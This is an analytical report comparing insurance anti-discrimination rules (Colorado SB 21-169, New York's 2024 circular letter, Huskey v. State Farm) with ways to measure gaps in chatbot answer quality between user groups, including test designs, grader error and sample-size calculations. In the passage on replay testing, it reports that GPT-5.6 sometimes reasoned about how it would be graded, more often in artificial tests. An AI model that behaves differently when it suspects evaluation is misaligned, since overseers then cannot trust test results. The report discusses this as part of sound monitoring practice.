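SB 21-169 bans insurers from unfairly discriminating based on race, color, national or ethnic origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression, religion or disability. The ban covers marketing, pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and claims handling. It does not apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial insurance.

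The duty to test is narrower than the ban. It covers external consumer data, which insurers use to supplement traditional factors such as medical history, and any algorithm or predictive model that uses such data. The act's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits and education. The ban would probably cover an insurer's chatbot that answers questions about claims, but the insurer would have to test the chatbot only if it used external consumer data.

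The act required the state's insurance commissioner to consult insurers and consumer representatives and then write separate rules for each type of insurance. Those rules must require each insurer to explain which external data it uses, maintain a system for detecting unfair discrimination, report the results and any action it took, and have an officer attest that the system runs continuously. Insurers do not have to ask customers about their race.

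Colorado has put most of this into Regulation 10-1-1, which at first covered only life insurers. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended it to private car and health insurers from October 15, 2025. An insurer that uses no external data must attest to that, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001*.

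SB 21-169 also reduces the risk that testing will create evidence for claimants. Documents that insurers give the regulator under the act are confidential, and claimants can't subpoena them or use them in private lawsuits. The regulator can still use them for enforcement, unlike the results of a privileged self-test under the ECOA. The protection applies to documents the regulator holds, so a claimant might still obtain the same results from the insurer's own files.

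### The test Colorado drafted

In September 2023 the state released the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a test for life insurers that use external data. It had five steps:

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white, using a statistical method based on names and addresses.
2. **Compare outcomes.** It compares approval rates and prices between these groups. It may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A difference counts if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.
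3. **Apply the threshold.** It investigates further if approval rates differ by at least five percentage points, or if a group's price per $1,000 of cover is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. **Find the cause.** It models its decisions twice using all its variables, once with estimated race and once without. If adding race changes the weight of an external variable, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.
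5. **Report.** It sends the regulator the results by April 1 each year, with the name and version of every model it tested.

Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants. This seven-point gap leads to the fourth step, which adds race to the model. Applicants' credit scores then carry less weight, which suggests that they were partly a proxy for race.

The second and third steps are workable, but they can miss gaps that affect small groups. If an insurer rejects 10% of its many white applicants and 15 of its 100 Black applicants, the difference reaches the five-point threshold but is not statistically significant, so the testing stops.

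The fourth step has a more serious flaw because it treats any change in a variable's weight, however small, as discrimination. Adding race to such a model will almost always change the other weights slightly. The step also tests only whether a variable affects the insurer's decisions, not whether it predicts when people die. SB 21-169 allows disparities that reasonably reflect insurance losses, so the draft could have classified variables that the act permits as discriminatory.

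The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of the test on June 17, 2024, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). A month later, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) described Colorado as still "grappling" with which statistical measures to prescribe.

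Regulation 10-1-1 required life insurers to describe their testing in a report due that December, but the state had not yet established the test, so insurers asked what to write. The Colorado Division of Insurance answered in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which waived the description for the 2024 and 2025 reports, according to ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements*.

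On June 10, 2026, Colorado reissued the bulletin without an end date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers can omit the description until the state adopts a test for their type of insurance. They must still comply with the rest of the regulation, including the yearly report, due December 1 for life insurers and July 1 for the others.

### New York's circular letter and the commissioners' tools

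New York's financial regulator moved faster by letting insurers choose the measures. It published a draft circular letter in January 2024 and the final version on July 11. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) points out that the letter covers underwriting and pricing and applies to AI systems even if they use no external data.

The letter sets out three steps for insurers that resemble the American disparate-impact test. An insurer first checks for disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated customers in any protected group that it can identify or reasonably infer from its existing data. If it finds such an effect, it needs a legitimate explanation. Even if it has one, the insurer, rather than a claimant, must look for a less discriminatory alternative that would reasonably meet its business needs, and repeat the search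 at least once a year.

Insurers should test a system for unfair discrimination before they start using it, regularly afterwards, and whenever they make a material change. The letter suggests several measures, such as the ratio between groups' odds of denial, but sets no threshold. Insurers also can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that its product complies. A similar rule for language models would affect a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model.

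The letter is guidance on existing law and, according to Alston & Bird, has no compliance date. Insurers must document their tests and show the documentation to the regulator on request. The letter contains no promise of confidentiality beyond the exceptions in the state's freedom of information law, so insurers have more reason to worry about what they write down than they do in Colorado.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written program for keeping their use of AI within existing law, and it lists the information that regulators may request. Alvarez and colleagues counted 13 jurisdictions that had adopted it by July 2024.

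The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help regulators decide which insurers to investigate. Twelve states, including Colorado, joined a pilot in 2026, and the NAIC planned to adopt the final tool that November, according to an Insurify article republished by Black Belt News Network. The article also reports that in an NAIC survey of health insurers from the previous year, 92% used or planned to use AI and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

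| Instrument | What it covers | Test | Threshold | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Regulation 10-1-1 | Life, private car and health insurance | None adopted | None adopted | A yearly report |
| Colorado, 2023 draft | Life insurance underwriting | Approvals and prices by estimated race | 5 points or 5% | A yearly report, had the state adopted it |
| New York, 2024 letter | Underwriting and pricing | Three steps, with measures chosen by the insurer | None | Documents on request |
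| NAIC model bulletin | All stages of insurance | None prescribed | None | Documents on request |

### Slower service for Black homeowners

Most of these rules concern who gets insurance and at what price, but *Huskey v. State Farm* is about how well an insurer serves people who already have a policy. That makes it closer to a complaint about a chatbot's answers.

In March 2022 a storm blew the roof membrane off a row of four attached townhomes in Evanston, Illinois. Riian Wynn, a Black homeowner in the row, and a white neighbor, both insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), State Farm demanded more documents and inspections from Wynn, took about three months longer to handle her claim and covered less of the cost. She estimates that she dealt with its employees at least 50 times.

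The other plaintiff, Jacqueline Huskey, waited more than a month for a first response after hail damaged her roof. Both women blame software that State Farm allegedly uses to separate straightforward claims from ones that might be fraudulent or complex. State Farm denies discriminating.

The comparison with the neighbor works like a single matched-prompt test, since the storm, the date and the insurer were the same, but one pair can't establish a pattern. For that, the plaintiffs rely on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states:

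| Experience with a claim | White policyholders | Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with employees | 49% | 58% |

The paperwork figures are the strongest evidence. If the respondents were a random sample of claimants, the true gap would probably lie between about 9 and 27 points. The evidence on interactions is weaker because the complaint reports only that chance would produce that difference less than 10% of the time, and its two answer categories, "one-to-three" and "three or more", overlap. The complaint does not say whether the researchers adjusted for the size or type of claim. If Black policyholders had more complicated damage, some of the extra paperwork could be legitimate.

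In September 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* proceed. The judge dismissed claims under two provisions of the Fair Housing Act, one about making homes unavailable and one about loans and other financial assistance. The surviving claim relies on the Act's ban on discrimination in services connected with the sale or rental of a home. The judge held that homeowners insurance is such a service, even after the customer moves in.

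The judge also accepted State Farm's decision to automate claims processing as a specific policy the plaintiffs could challenge, without requiring them to identify which part of the software caused the disparity. This weakens Abiri and Towfigh's objection that courts can find no specific practice to strike down in a generative model. But the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, and the plaintiffs will need more evidence to win.

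The plaintiffs suing State Farm have had trouble getting evidence. In February 2024 a judge limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to State Farm's screening tools and postponed access to data on all customers' claims. The judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025 the court denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel State Farm to provide more evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* page reports that evidence-gathering was still under way in February 2026. The court had not certified the case as a class action.

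In a second Illinois lawsuit, Connectors Realty similarly alleges that State Farm presumes claims from mostly Black zip codes to be fraudulent. A judge refused to rule for State Farm without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024).

*Huskey* shows that worse service can support a disparate-impact claim even when nobody was refused the product. If a homeowners insurer's claims chatbot misread African American English and delayed repairs, a customer could make much the same argument. This argument would not apply to wrong answers from a shopping or tax chatbot, because the Fair Housing Act covers only housing.

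### The insurers' defense

Insurers argue that a price based on risk is fair even if it differs between groups. Suppose customers with low credit scores file claims that cost 20% more on average, and Black customers are more likely to have low scores. An insurer that charges everyone with a low score 20% more will charge Black customers more on average, but the reason is the higher expected cost of insuring people with low scores. If the insurer had to ignore credit scores, customers with high scores would pay too much and might move to a competitor.

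State insurance law generally accepts this reasoning. Illinois, for example, bans unfair racial discrimination between people who present "essentially the same hazard", meaning similar risks. Federal law also gives insurers some protection. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal statute usually does not apply if it would interfere with a state's regulation of insurance. In an earlier case about caps on health coverage for AIDS, the federal appeals court in Chicago said judges should not decide whether an insurer's coverage limits are actuarially sound, meaning justified by expected costs.

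The insurance industry also spent more than ten years challenging the federal housing department's disparate-impact rule, partly to protect risk-based pricing. It lost in September 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court Rules in Favor of HUD in Disparate Impact Rule Case* (2023).

Regulators reply that insurers must prove the connection with risk. Colorado's act treats a disparity as unfair when it "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to losses and costs. If the insurer in the example charged customers with low scores 35% more, their higher claims would justify only part of the difference. In a 2022 bulletin quoted in the *Huskey* complaint, California's insurance department warned that models based on external data often "lack a sufficient actuarial nexus to the risk of loss". In New York, a real connection with risk isn't enough if a less discriminatory method would reasonably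 meet the insurer's needs.

Insurers are right that unequal average prices don't prove unfairness. But they hold the claims data, so it is reasonable to make them show that higher prices match higher costs. Even those data can be misleading when the risk is fraud. If an insurer investigates Black customers more often, it will find more fraud among them, and a model trained on the results will recommend investigating them even more.

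### Whether wrong answers have a similar defense

Insurers can defend charging one group more when the higher price accurately reflects that group's risk. This defense doesn't apply to a language model's wrong answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong tax return deadline to someone who writes in dialect, no fact about dialect speakers makes that deadline correct.

A company could still argue that some groups ask harder questions, much as an insurer argues that some groups have higher risks. That could explain a difference in overall error rates, but not a difference found in a matched-prompt test.

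The company could also argue that some users cost more to serve because dialect data are scarce and expensive to train on. Insurers may charge more for the same cover when a customer costs more to serve. A chatbot company that charges everyone the same subscription but gives some users less accurate answers has not adjusted its price to its costs. A court might accept the expense as a business justification, but the company would have to show how much a fix costs.

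Refusals are the closest parallel to insurers' risk-based decisions. A model that refuses requests because they seem dangerous is sorting them by risk, as State Farm's software allegedly does when it flags claims. A company could defend its model's unequal refusal rates by showing that whatever triggers the refusals predicts misuse. That defense would be hard to make for Gemma 3's unequal refusals to complete Wikipedia sentences, because completing them carries little risk whoever asks.

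The judge in *Huskey* made a similar distinction between price and service. She found that a claim about slow and burdensome processing does not, on its face, require a court to decide what is actuarially sound. She allowed State Farm to raise the McCarran-Ferguson defense again if the evidence shows that it does.

### What a rule for language models could borrow

Colorado's draft shows how specific a monitoring rule can be. A similar rule for chatbots could name a test, set a yearly reporting date and require the company to identify the model version it tested. It could also require a senior officer to sign the report.

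The five-point threshold would work poorly for chatbots. GPT-5.5's dialect gap of 3.1 points in Yang's test would pass, although it means about a third more wrong answers. A chatbot rule should therefore also compare error rates. The significance test would matter less than for insurers, because a company can run enough prompts to detect even very small gaps.

Writing such a rule for chatbots would probably take longer than it has for insurance. Colorado has to define a test for each type of insurance, but approvals and prices are easy to count. A chatbot regulator would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer in tutoring, shopping, tax and every other use it wanted to cover. New York finished its letter in about six months by leaving such choices to companies, but two insurers can both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

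A legislature could first set a reporting date and require companies to describe their tests and results to a regulator, which would set a threshold after seeing several years of figures. Colorado instead waived the description of testing until it had chosen a test, and so gave up information that could have helped it choose.

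## Designing the comparison: test prompts, scoring and sample sizes

Colorado's insurance regulator has still not chosen a statistical test, and a company that wants to compare a chatbot's answers between groups has no official test to copy. The company must decide which conversations to compare, how to score the answers, how many to grade and how large a gap calls for action. A poor choice can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

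Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found little agreement on any of these decisions. Their report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 for officials, developers, academics and outside testers. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, baselines to measure against and thresholds that would trigger a review. Nobody had settled how often to monitor. Companies also often lack verified correct answers ("ground truth") and know little about who their users are.

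Participants also asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events. Rao and colleagues record the question but give no method for answering it. They drew on what practitioners said and published up to mid-2025, so some companies may have better methods they keep private. But a regulator reviewing a company's monitoring has no accepted standard to apply and will have to judge the company's own reasons for its choices. Those reasons are more convincing if the company wrote them down before it saw the results.

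### Three designs

A company can run matched-prompt tests on a schedule, replay real conversations with one identity signal changed, or score live conversations and compare the scores by group.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-prompt test | Whether a signal, such as dialect, changes the answer | How many users get worse answers |
| Replay with one signal changed | Whether the signal matters for questions that users really ask | Whether users would have recovered by rephrasing |
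| Live scoring by group | How often each group gets wrong answers | Why the groups differ |

Matched-prompt tests are the easiest to run because they only require asking the chatbot questions. A deployer, a regulator or a customer can run one without the provider's help. It is harder to make sure that the two versions of a prompt differ only in the signal. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English for researchers. The instructions told the workers to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but many also removed swear words they should have kept. A search for common swear words found more in the original than in the rewritten version for over 10% of the pairs. If a model responded worse to the originals, the swearing could have been the cause.

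Speakers of the dialect should check every pair of prompts. The test should also include a control, such as a second standard English wording of each question. Models can give different answers to the same question, so some answers will change between any two wordings. Only a change larger than the one in the control is evidence of a problem with how the model handles the dialect.

A matched-prompt test can't detect a problem that its designers didn't think of. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking for problems where data are easy to get. A company could test common American names and well-documented dialects for years and never test the English of recent Somali immigrants.

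Replay uses real questions as test prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses it to predict a new model's behavior. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. To look for an answer-quality gap, a company would generate that reply twice, for example with a different name in the chatbot's memory each time.

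Replay works well when the signal is separate from the question, such as a name or a stored profile. Dialect affects wording throughout a conversation, so testers would have to rewrite all the user's messages without changing their meaning. Replay is also harder for agents, because their actions change files and accounts outside the conversation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used another model to simulate the agent's tools, then had a judge model try to identify the real session. The judge picked the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

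One advantage of replay is that the model is less likely to treat it as a test. In the same system card (a report on safety tests), OpenAI says that during replays GPT-5.6 very rarely reasoned about how it would be graded, but that it did so significantly more often in some artificial tests. A question about washing a jacket probably doesn't look like a test either, though a long series of exam questions might.

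In live scoring, the company samples real conversations, grades the answers and compares error rates between groups of users. This is the only one of these designs that measures what happened to real users, so it comes closest to what the British Consumer Duty requires. But the company needs to know which group each user belongs to. Users also differ in what they ask as well as in how they write, so a gap in error rates may partly reflect different questions.

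Kearney and colleagues combined features of these designs by placing real conversations before a fixed set of questions. Every group faced the same questions, so subject matter could differ only in the earlier conversations. A company could use the same design with questions whose correct answers it knows, to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

Each test should be the responsibility of the company with the access needed to run it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that deployers are closest to users and should run rigorous evaluations, while providers should disclose whom they serve. A provider can run matched prompts on its model before each release, but only the company that runs a tax chatbot sees what its customers ask. That company could run matched prompts after every update and score a live sample once or twice a year.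 If a gap appears in the live sample but not with the matched prompts, the groups may be asking different questions, or the model may be responding to a signal that the prompts didn't test.

### OpenAI's study of user names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) used a replay-style comparison to test how users' names affect ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT often has a user's name because the user gave it in an earlier conversation or asked for help with an email. The researchers submitted the same request under different names, such as John and Amanda, and compared the replies.

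The study covered six models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o compared both replies without the names and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. It also analyzed real ChatGPT conversations and reported only overall patterns, so the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of its study, reports no difference in overall quality, accuracy or hallucination rate, whatever gender or race a name suggested. Names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. Requests to write a story produced the most such stereotypes.

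This is good news about names, but names are only one signal. The wording of each request stayed the same, whereas a real user whose name suggests she is Black may also write in African American English. The names were common in the United States, and the conversations were mainly in English. The summary gives no accuracy rates, so readers can't tell how small a gap the study could have found.

The results on race are weaker than those on gender. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones. GPT-4o also found fewer racial stereotypes, perhaps partly because it missed some. OpenAI says the model's accuracy as a judge needs more work.

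OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests in 2024, but the version in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 is narrower. A user gives the name Brian or Ashley and then asks for something such as a fairytale. GPT-4o rates harmful stereotypes in the replies to more than 600 requests, and OpenAI divides the result by ten because it chose requests about ten times as likely to produce such stereotypes as ordinary ones. It picked them because an older model, GPT-4o mini, had shown bias on them, so they may miss new weaknesses. The test compares only male and female names and doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could pass it at every release and still give some groups worse answers.

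### Scoring the answers

Questions with known answers are the easiest to score. A tax deadline or the washing instructions for a jacket are the same for everyone, so a program can often check the reply against a key. Somebody has to update the key when the law or the product changes. The company should count wrong answers, refusals and unnecessary requests for clarification separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

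Many useful answers have no single correct version, but a specialist can grade them against a written checklist. For a question about how to dispute a bill, the checklist might include whether the reply gives the right deadline and the address for the letter. Graders may judge an answer more harshly when the question is in dialect. In a matched-prompt test, the company can prevent this by showing them the standard English version of the question with both answers. Two specialists should grade some of the same answers independently to show how often they disagree.

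A language model can grade thousands of answers quickly, but high agreement with human graders can be misleading. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are correct, a grader that passes every answer will agree with a perfect human grader 95% of the time while catching no errors. The company needs to know, for each group, how often the grader fails correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

Complaints are free to collect, but people aren't all equally likely to complain. According to Rao and colleagues, users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and some never report a problem because reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 5% of group A and 8% of group B. If a fifth of the affected users in group A complain, but only a tenth in group B do, the complaint rates are 1.0% and 0.8%. Group B then appears to be better served,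 even though a larger share of its users got wrong answers.

Repeat questions are somewhat better evidence than complaints. A user who asks the same thing again in standard English has probably been misunderstood, and a program can search for such cases. But a user who believes a wrong answer doesn't ask again. Complaints and repeat questions are useful for choosing conversations to review, but they are a poor basis for estimating a gap in answer quality.

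### When the grader creates the gap

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in both standard English and a dialect. An automated grader wrongly fails 2% of the correct answers in standard English and 5% of those in the dialect, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the question. It never passes a wrong answer. The measured accuracy is then:

- Standard English: 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%
- Dialect: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

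The grader has created a gap of 2.85 points, nearly as large as the 3.1 points that Yang found for GPT-5.5. Grading more answers won't remove this false gap and will only make it look more certain.

A grader can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true accuracy is 95% in standard English and 92% in the dialect. If the grader misreads the dialect in the same ways as the chatbot, it may pass 40% of the wrong answers in the dialect. The measured accuracy in the dialect then rises to 95.2%, and the gap disappears. This is most likely when the grader and the chatbot are built on the same model.

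The general formula is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

Here *a* is the true accuracy, *f* the share of correct answers that the grader fails and *g* the share of wrong answers that it passes. If specialists regrade a random sample from each group, the company can estimate *f* and *g* and solve for the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − g) ÷ (1 − f − g)

Estimating *f* this way takes a lot of work. To show reliably that a grader fails 5% of correct answers in one group and 2% in the other, specialists would have to check about 590 correct answers from each. Having them regrade everything the grader failed usually takes less work. With 1,060 answers per group, the grader in the first example would fail about 73 in standard English and 103 in the dialect, and regrading those 176 answers would remove the false gap completely. The specialists should also check a sample of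 the answers that passed, because wrongly passed answers could hide a real gap.

### How many answers to grade

Suppose a company wants to detect a difference between 95% accuracy in one group and 92% in another. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, and it tests at the 5% level, so it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of graded answers it needs from each group is:

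n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The calculation gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

The required number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Detecting half the gap, 95% against 93.5%, takes about 3,780 answers per group.

Randomly drawn conversations are a much less efficient sample when one group is small. If the group with 92% accuracy makes up 5% of users, the total number of conversations needed is:

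N = 7.85 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.95 + 0.0736 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 13,300

Only about 660 of these conversations would come from the smaller group, and the company would grade more than 12,600 from the larger one, far more than it needs. If it can identify the groups before grading, it can grade 1,060 conversations from each, or 2,120 in total, less than a sixth as many. It would still have to search about 21,200 conversations to find 1,060 from the smaller group.

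Matched prompts need fewer answers, because each question serves as its own comparison. Only the questions that the chatbot gets right in one version and wrong in the other provide information about the gap. If 4% are right only in standard English and 1% are right only in the dialect, the gap is again three points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it. Yang's test had about 300 problems in each of four subjects. The combined total is plenty, but a single subject probably has too few problems to establish a three-point gap.

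These figures assume that the answers are independent. Asking 50 questions in 20 slightly different ways produces 1,000 answers, but they contain much less information than answers to 1,000 different questions. The same problem arises when a few people supply many of the conversations. The sample has to grow by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *r* is the correlation between results for the same user. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the required sample rises from 13,300 conversations to about 18,600.

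Rare events need particular care. If a chatbot refuses none of 300 requests from one group, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1%, yet standard software may show no margin of error. OpenAI gives a similar warning about one of its monitoring tests for GPT-5.6. Some results rested on two to five cases, and the error bars could be misleadingly small when the monitor had caught none of them.

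### Why the four-fifths rule misses the gap

The four-fifths rule is the 80% threshold that American regulators use for hiring. The chatbot's accuracy rates of 92% and 95% have a ratio of 0.97, so it passes easily.

Yet its error rates are 8% and 5%, so wrong answers are 1.6 times as common in the worse-served group. The rule would flag a problem only if that group's accuracy fell below 76%, at which point the group would be getting wrong answers nearly five times as often as the other group.

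The rule works better for hiring because selection rates are often low. If an employer hires 10% of one group and 6% of another, the ratio is 0.6, which makes the difference easy to see. A chatbot's accuracy is usually close to 100%, so even a large relative difference in error rates between groups leaves the ratio of their accuracies close to one.

The ratio of two groups' error rates can make a small difference look large. If a chatbot is wrong 0.1% of the time for one group and 0.2% for another, its errors are twice as common in the second group, but only one more answer in a thousand is wrong. A company should therefore report both the ratio and the difference in percentage points.

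### When groups ask different questions

Suppose a tax chatbot correctly answers 97% of simple questions and 80% of questions about income from two countries, whoever asks. The harder questions make up 10% of what most users ask and 40% of what recent immigrants ask. Overall accuracy is then 95.3% for most users and 90.2% for recent immigrants. The 5.1-point gap comes entirely from the difference in what the two groups ask.

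To separate the two effects, the company can compare accuracy within each type of question and then apply the same mix of questions to both groups. In this example, the adjusted gap is zero. A remaining gap would suggest that the chatbot responds differently to how the immigrants write or to information it has about them.

The company should also report the unadjusted gap, because that is what its users experience. Nearly one in ten questions from immigrants gets a wrong answer, and better training on foreign income would help. The adjustment can also go wrong if the program that sorts questions by type misreads dialect and puts many dialect questions in an "unclear" category. The chatbot's failure to understand them would then look like a difference in question type, and the adjustment would remove part of the gap the company was looking for.

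### Many groups and repeated tests

A company that makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the chatbot serves everyone equally. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons and test each at the 0.5% level. Detecting the gap between 95% and 92% would then take about 1,790 answers per group instead of 1,060. The company could collect fewer answers by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating any other gap as a lead to check with new data.

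Kearney and colleagues tested each question at the 5% level to see whether a model's replies differed between groups. If the groups' replies did not really differ, about 5% of questions would still show a difference by chance. Chance could therefore explain part of the 10% to 20% they found for non-binary users, but the figures of about 50% for some other groups are far too high to be due to chance alone.

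Testing every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company draws a fresh sample each month and tests it at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead adds each sample to a growing pool and tests the pool ten times, the chance is about 19%. Testing the pool at roughly the 1% level each time brings the overall chance back to 5%.

Another way to limit false alarms is to draw a second sample and act only if the gap appears again. The chance of a false alarm in both samples is about 0.25%. But if each has 80% power, the chance of detecting a real gap in both is only 64%, so the samples need to be larger.

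### When the model changes

After an update, the company should ask the old and new models the same questions and grade all the answers with the same version of the grader. If the grader changed too, the company couldn't tell whether the model or the grader had caused a difference in scores. The company should therefore save the old model's answers and grade them again rather than rely on their old scores.

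A fixed set of questions becomes less useful once developers train the chatbot to pass it. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. To limit this, the company can keep some questions secret from the developers and replace some each year.

Deployers may not control when the model changes. Some workshop participants said they struggled to keep up with their vendors' rapid releases. A deployer that tests only after announced updates could miss unannounced changes, which is a reason to test on a fixed schedule too.

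Replay can give early warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that OpenAI's method predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time. In their forum post on the method, which describes the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers count only behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so an increase in wrong answers from 5% to 7% would be left out. They also predicted undesired behavior across all users, which is easier than predicting a difference between groups. OpenAI can check its forecasts by repeating the measurement on real conversations after release, and a company that monitors for gaps should do the same.

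### Setting the alarm

An alarm threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing models' fairness, gives bias triple weight in the most harmful uses, double weight in a middle category and single weight in mild ones. A company could likewise investigate a three-point gap in shopping advice but a one-point gap in medical advice. The stricter threshold requires larger samples, because detecting a difference between 95% and 94% takes about 8,200 answers per group.

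*HALF* puts general-purpose chatbots in the mild category, on the grounds that their users usually have other sources of information and understand the system's limits. That classification is hard to accept when someone asks ChatGPT whether to go to the hospital. The researchers acknowledge that their categories are subjective and that the weights can vary by use. For a general chatbot, it makes more sense to set thresholds by type of question than by product.

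A threshold also needs a rule about uncertainty. With 1,060 answers per group and a measured accuracy of 95% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 1.9 points. The company could say that it found no gap of three points, but not that the groups get equally good answers. It would need a much larger sample to show that it had kept a promise to hold the gap below one point.

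Responding to a measured gap in two stages works better than responding in one. A company might draw a second sample whenever the gap exceeds two percentage points or errors are 1.5 times as common in one group, and start a formal investigation if the second sample confirms the gap. Accuracy rates of 95% and 92% would meet both criteria for a second sample, because the gap is three points and errors are 1.6 times as common in the second group. The company should set these thresholds before the first test.

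### The cost of grading

Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organizations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that having a person check the answers adds to it. The design of the test makes a large difference. Suppose a specialist takes five minutes to grade an answer and costs $60 an hour:

| What specialists grade | Answers | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of conversations | 13,300 | 1,108 | $66,500 |
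| Equal samples from two known groups | 2,120 | 177 | $10,600 |
| All 176 failures and 400 passes from an automated grader | 576 | 48 | $2,880 |

The last row uses the equal samples and leaves out the cost of running the automated grader. The 400 passes, 200 from each group, are there to catch a grader whose errors hide a gap. In the earlier example, where the grader passed 40% of the wrong answers in the dialect, about seven of the 200 dialect passes would be wrong. That would be enough to show that the grader needed a closer check, but too few to measure the gap precisely.

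## Finding out which users belong to which group

Scoring live conversations costs much less when a company knows which group each user belongs to, but most chatbot companies don't ask about race, schooling or first language. A company can fill that gap, or work around it, in six ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

| Method | Which users it covers | Accuracy of the label | Privacy cost | Main legal limit |
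|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in test prompts | None | Exact, because testers choose it | None | None |
| Volunteer panel | The volunteers | High | Low | Explicit consent in the EU |
| Optional question to everyone | Those who answer | High | Moderate | Explicit consent in the EU |
| Area statistics | Users with a known address | Low for individuals | Moderate | Ordinary data protection rules |
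| Surname and address | Users with both, mainly Americans | Good for some groups, useless for others | High | GDPR Article 9, state consent laws |
| Guesses from a user's writing | Nearly everyone | Uncertain | Highest | GDPR Article 9, state consent laws |

### Test prompts and volunteers

In a matched-prompt test, the testers decide which group each prompt signals, so they need no data about users. They should signal each group in more than one way, because Haq and Saldías found far more refusals when a user stated that he was Black than when only his dialect suggested it.

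Writing the prompts in dialect is the hard part. Haq and Saldías drafted theirs with a language model and checked them against linguists' descriptions of the dialect. One prompt began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", but few people would write to a tax chatbot that way. They decided against having native speakers rewrite the questions freely because that can change how hard a question is. A company could instead list the facts each question must contain and let speakers word it as they normally would.

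To see how its chatbot serves real people, a company can recruit a panel of volunteers who state their own race, schooling and first language, then grade their conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used the chat histories of 1,057 people who had also completed a demographic survey, so recruiting on this scale is possible. Detecting a gap between 95% and 92% accuracy would take about 300 volunteers from each group if each supplied five conversations and results from the same person were only weakly correlated (0.1).

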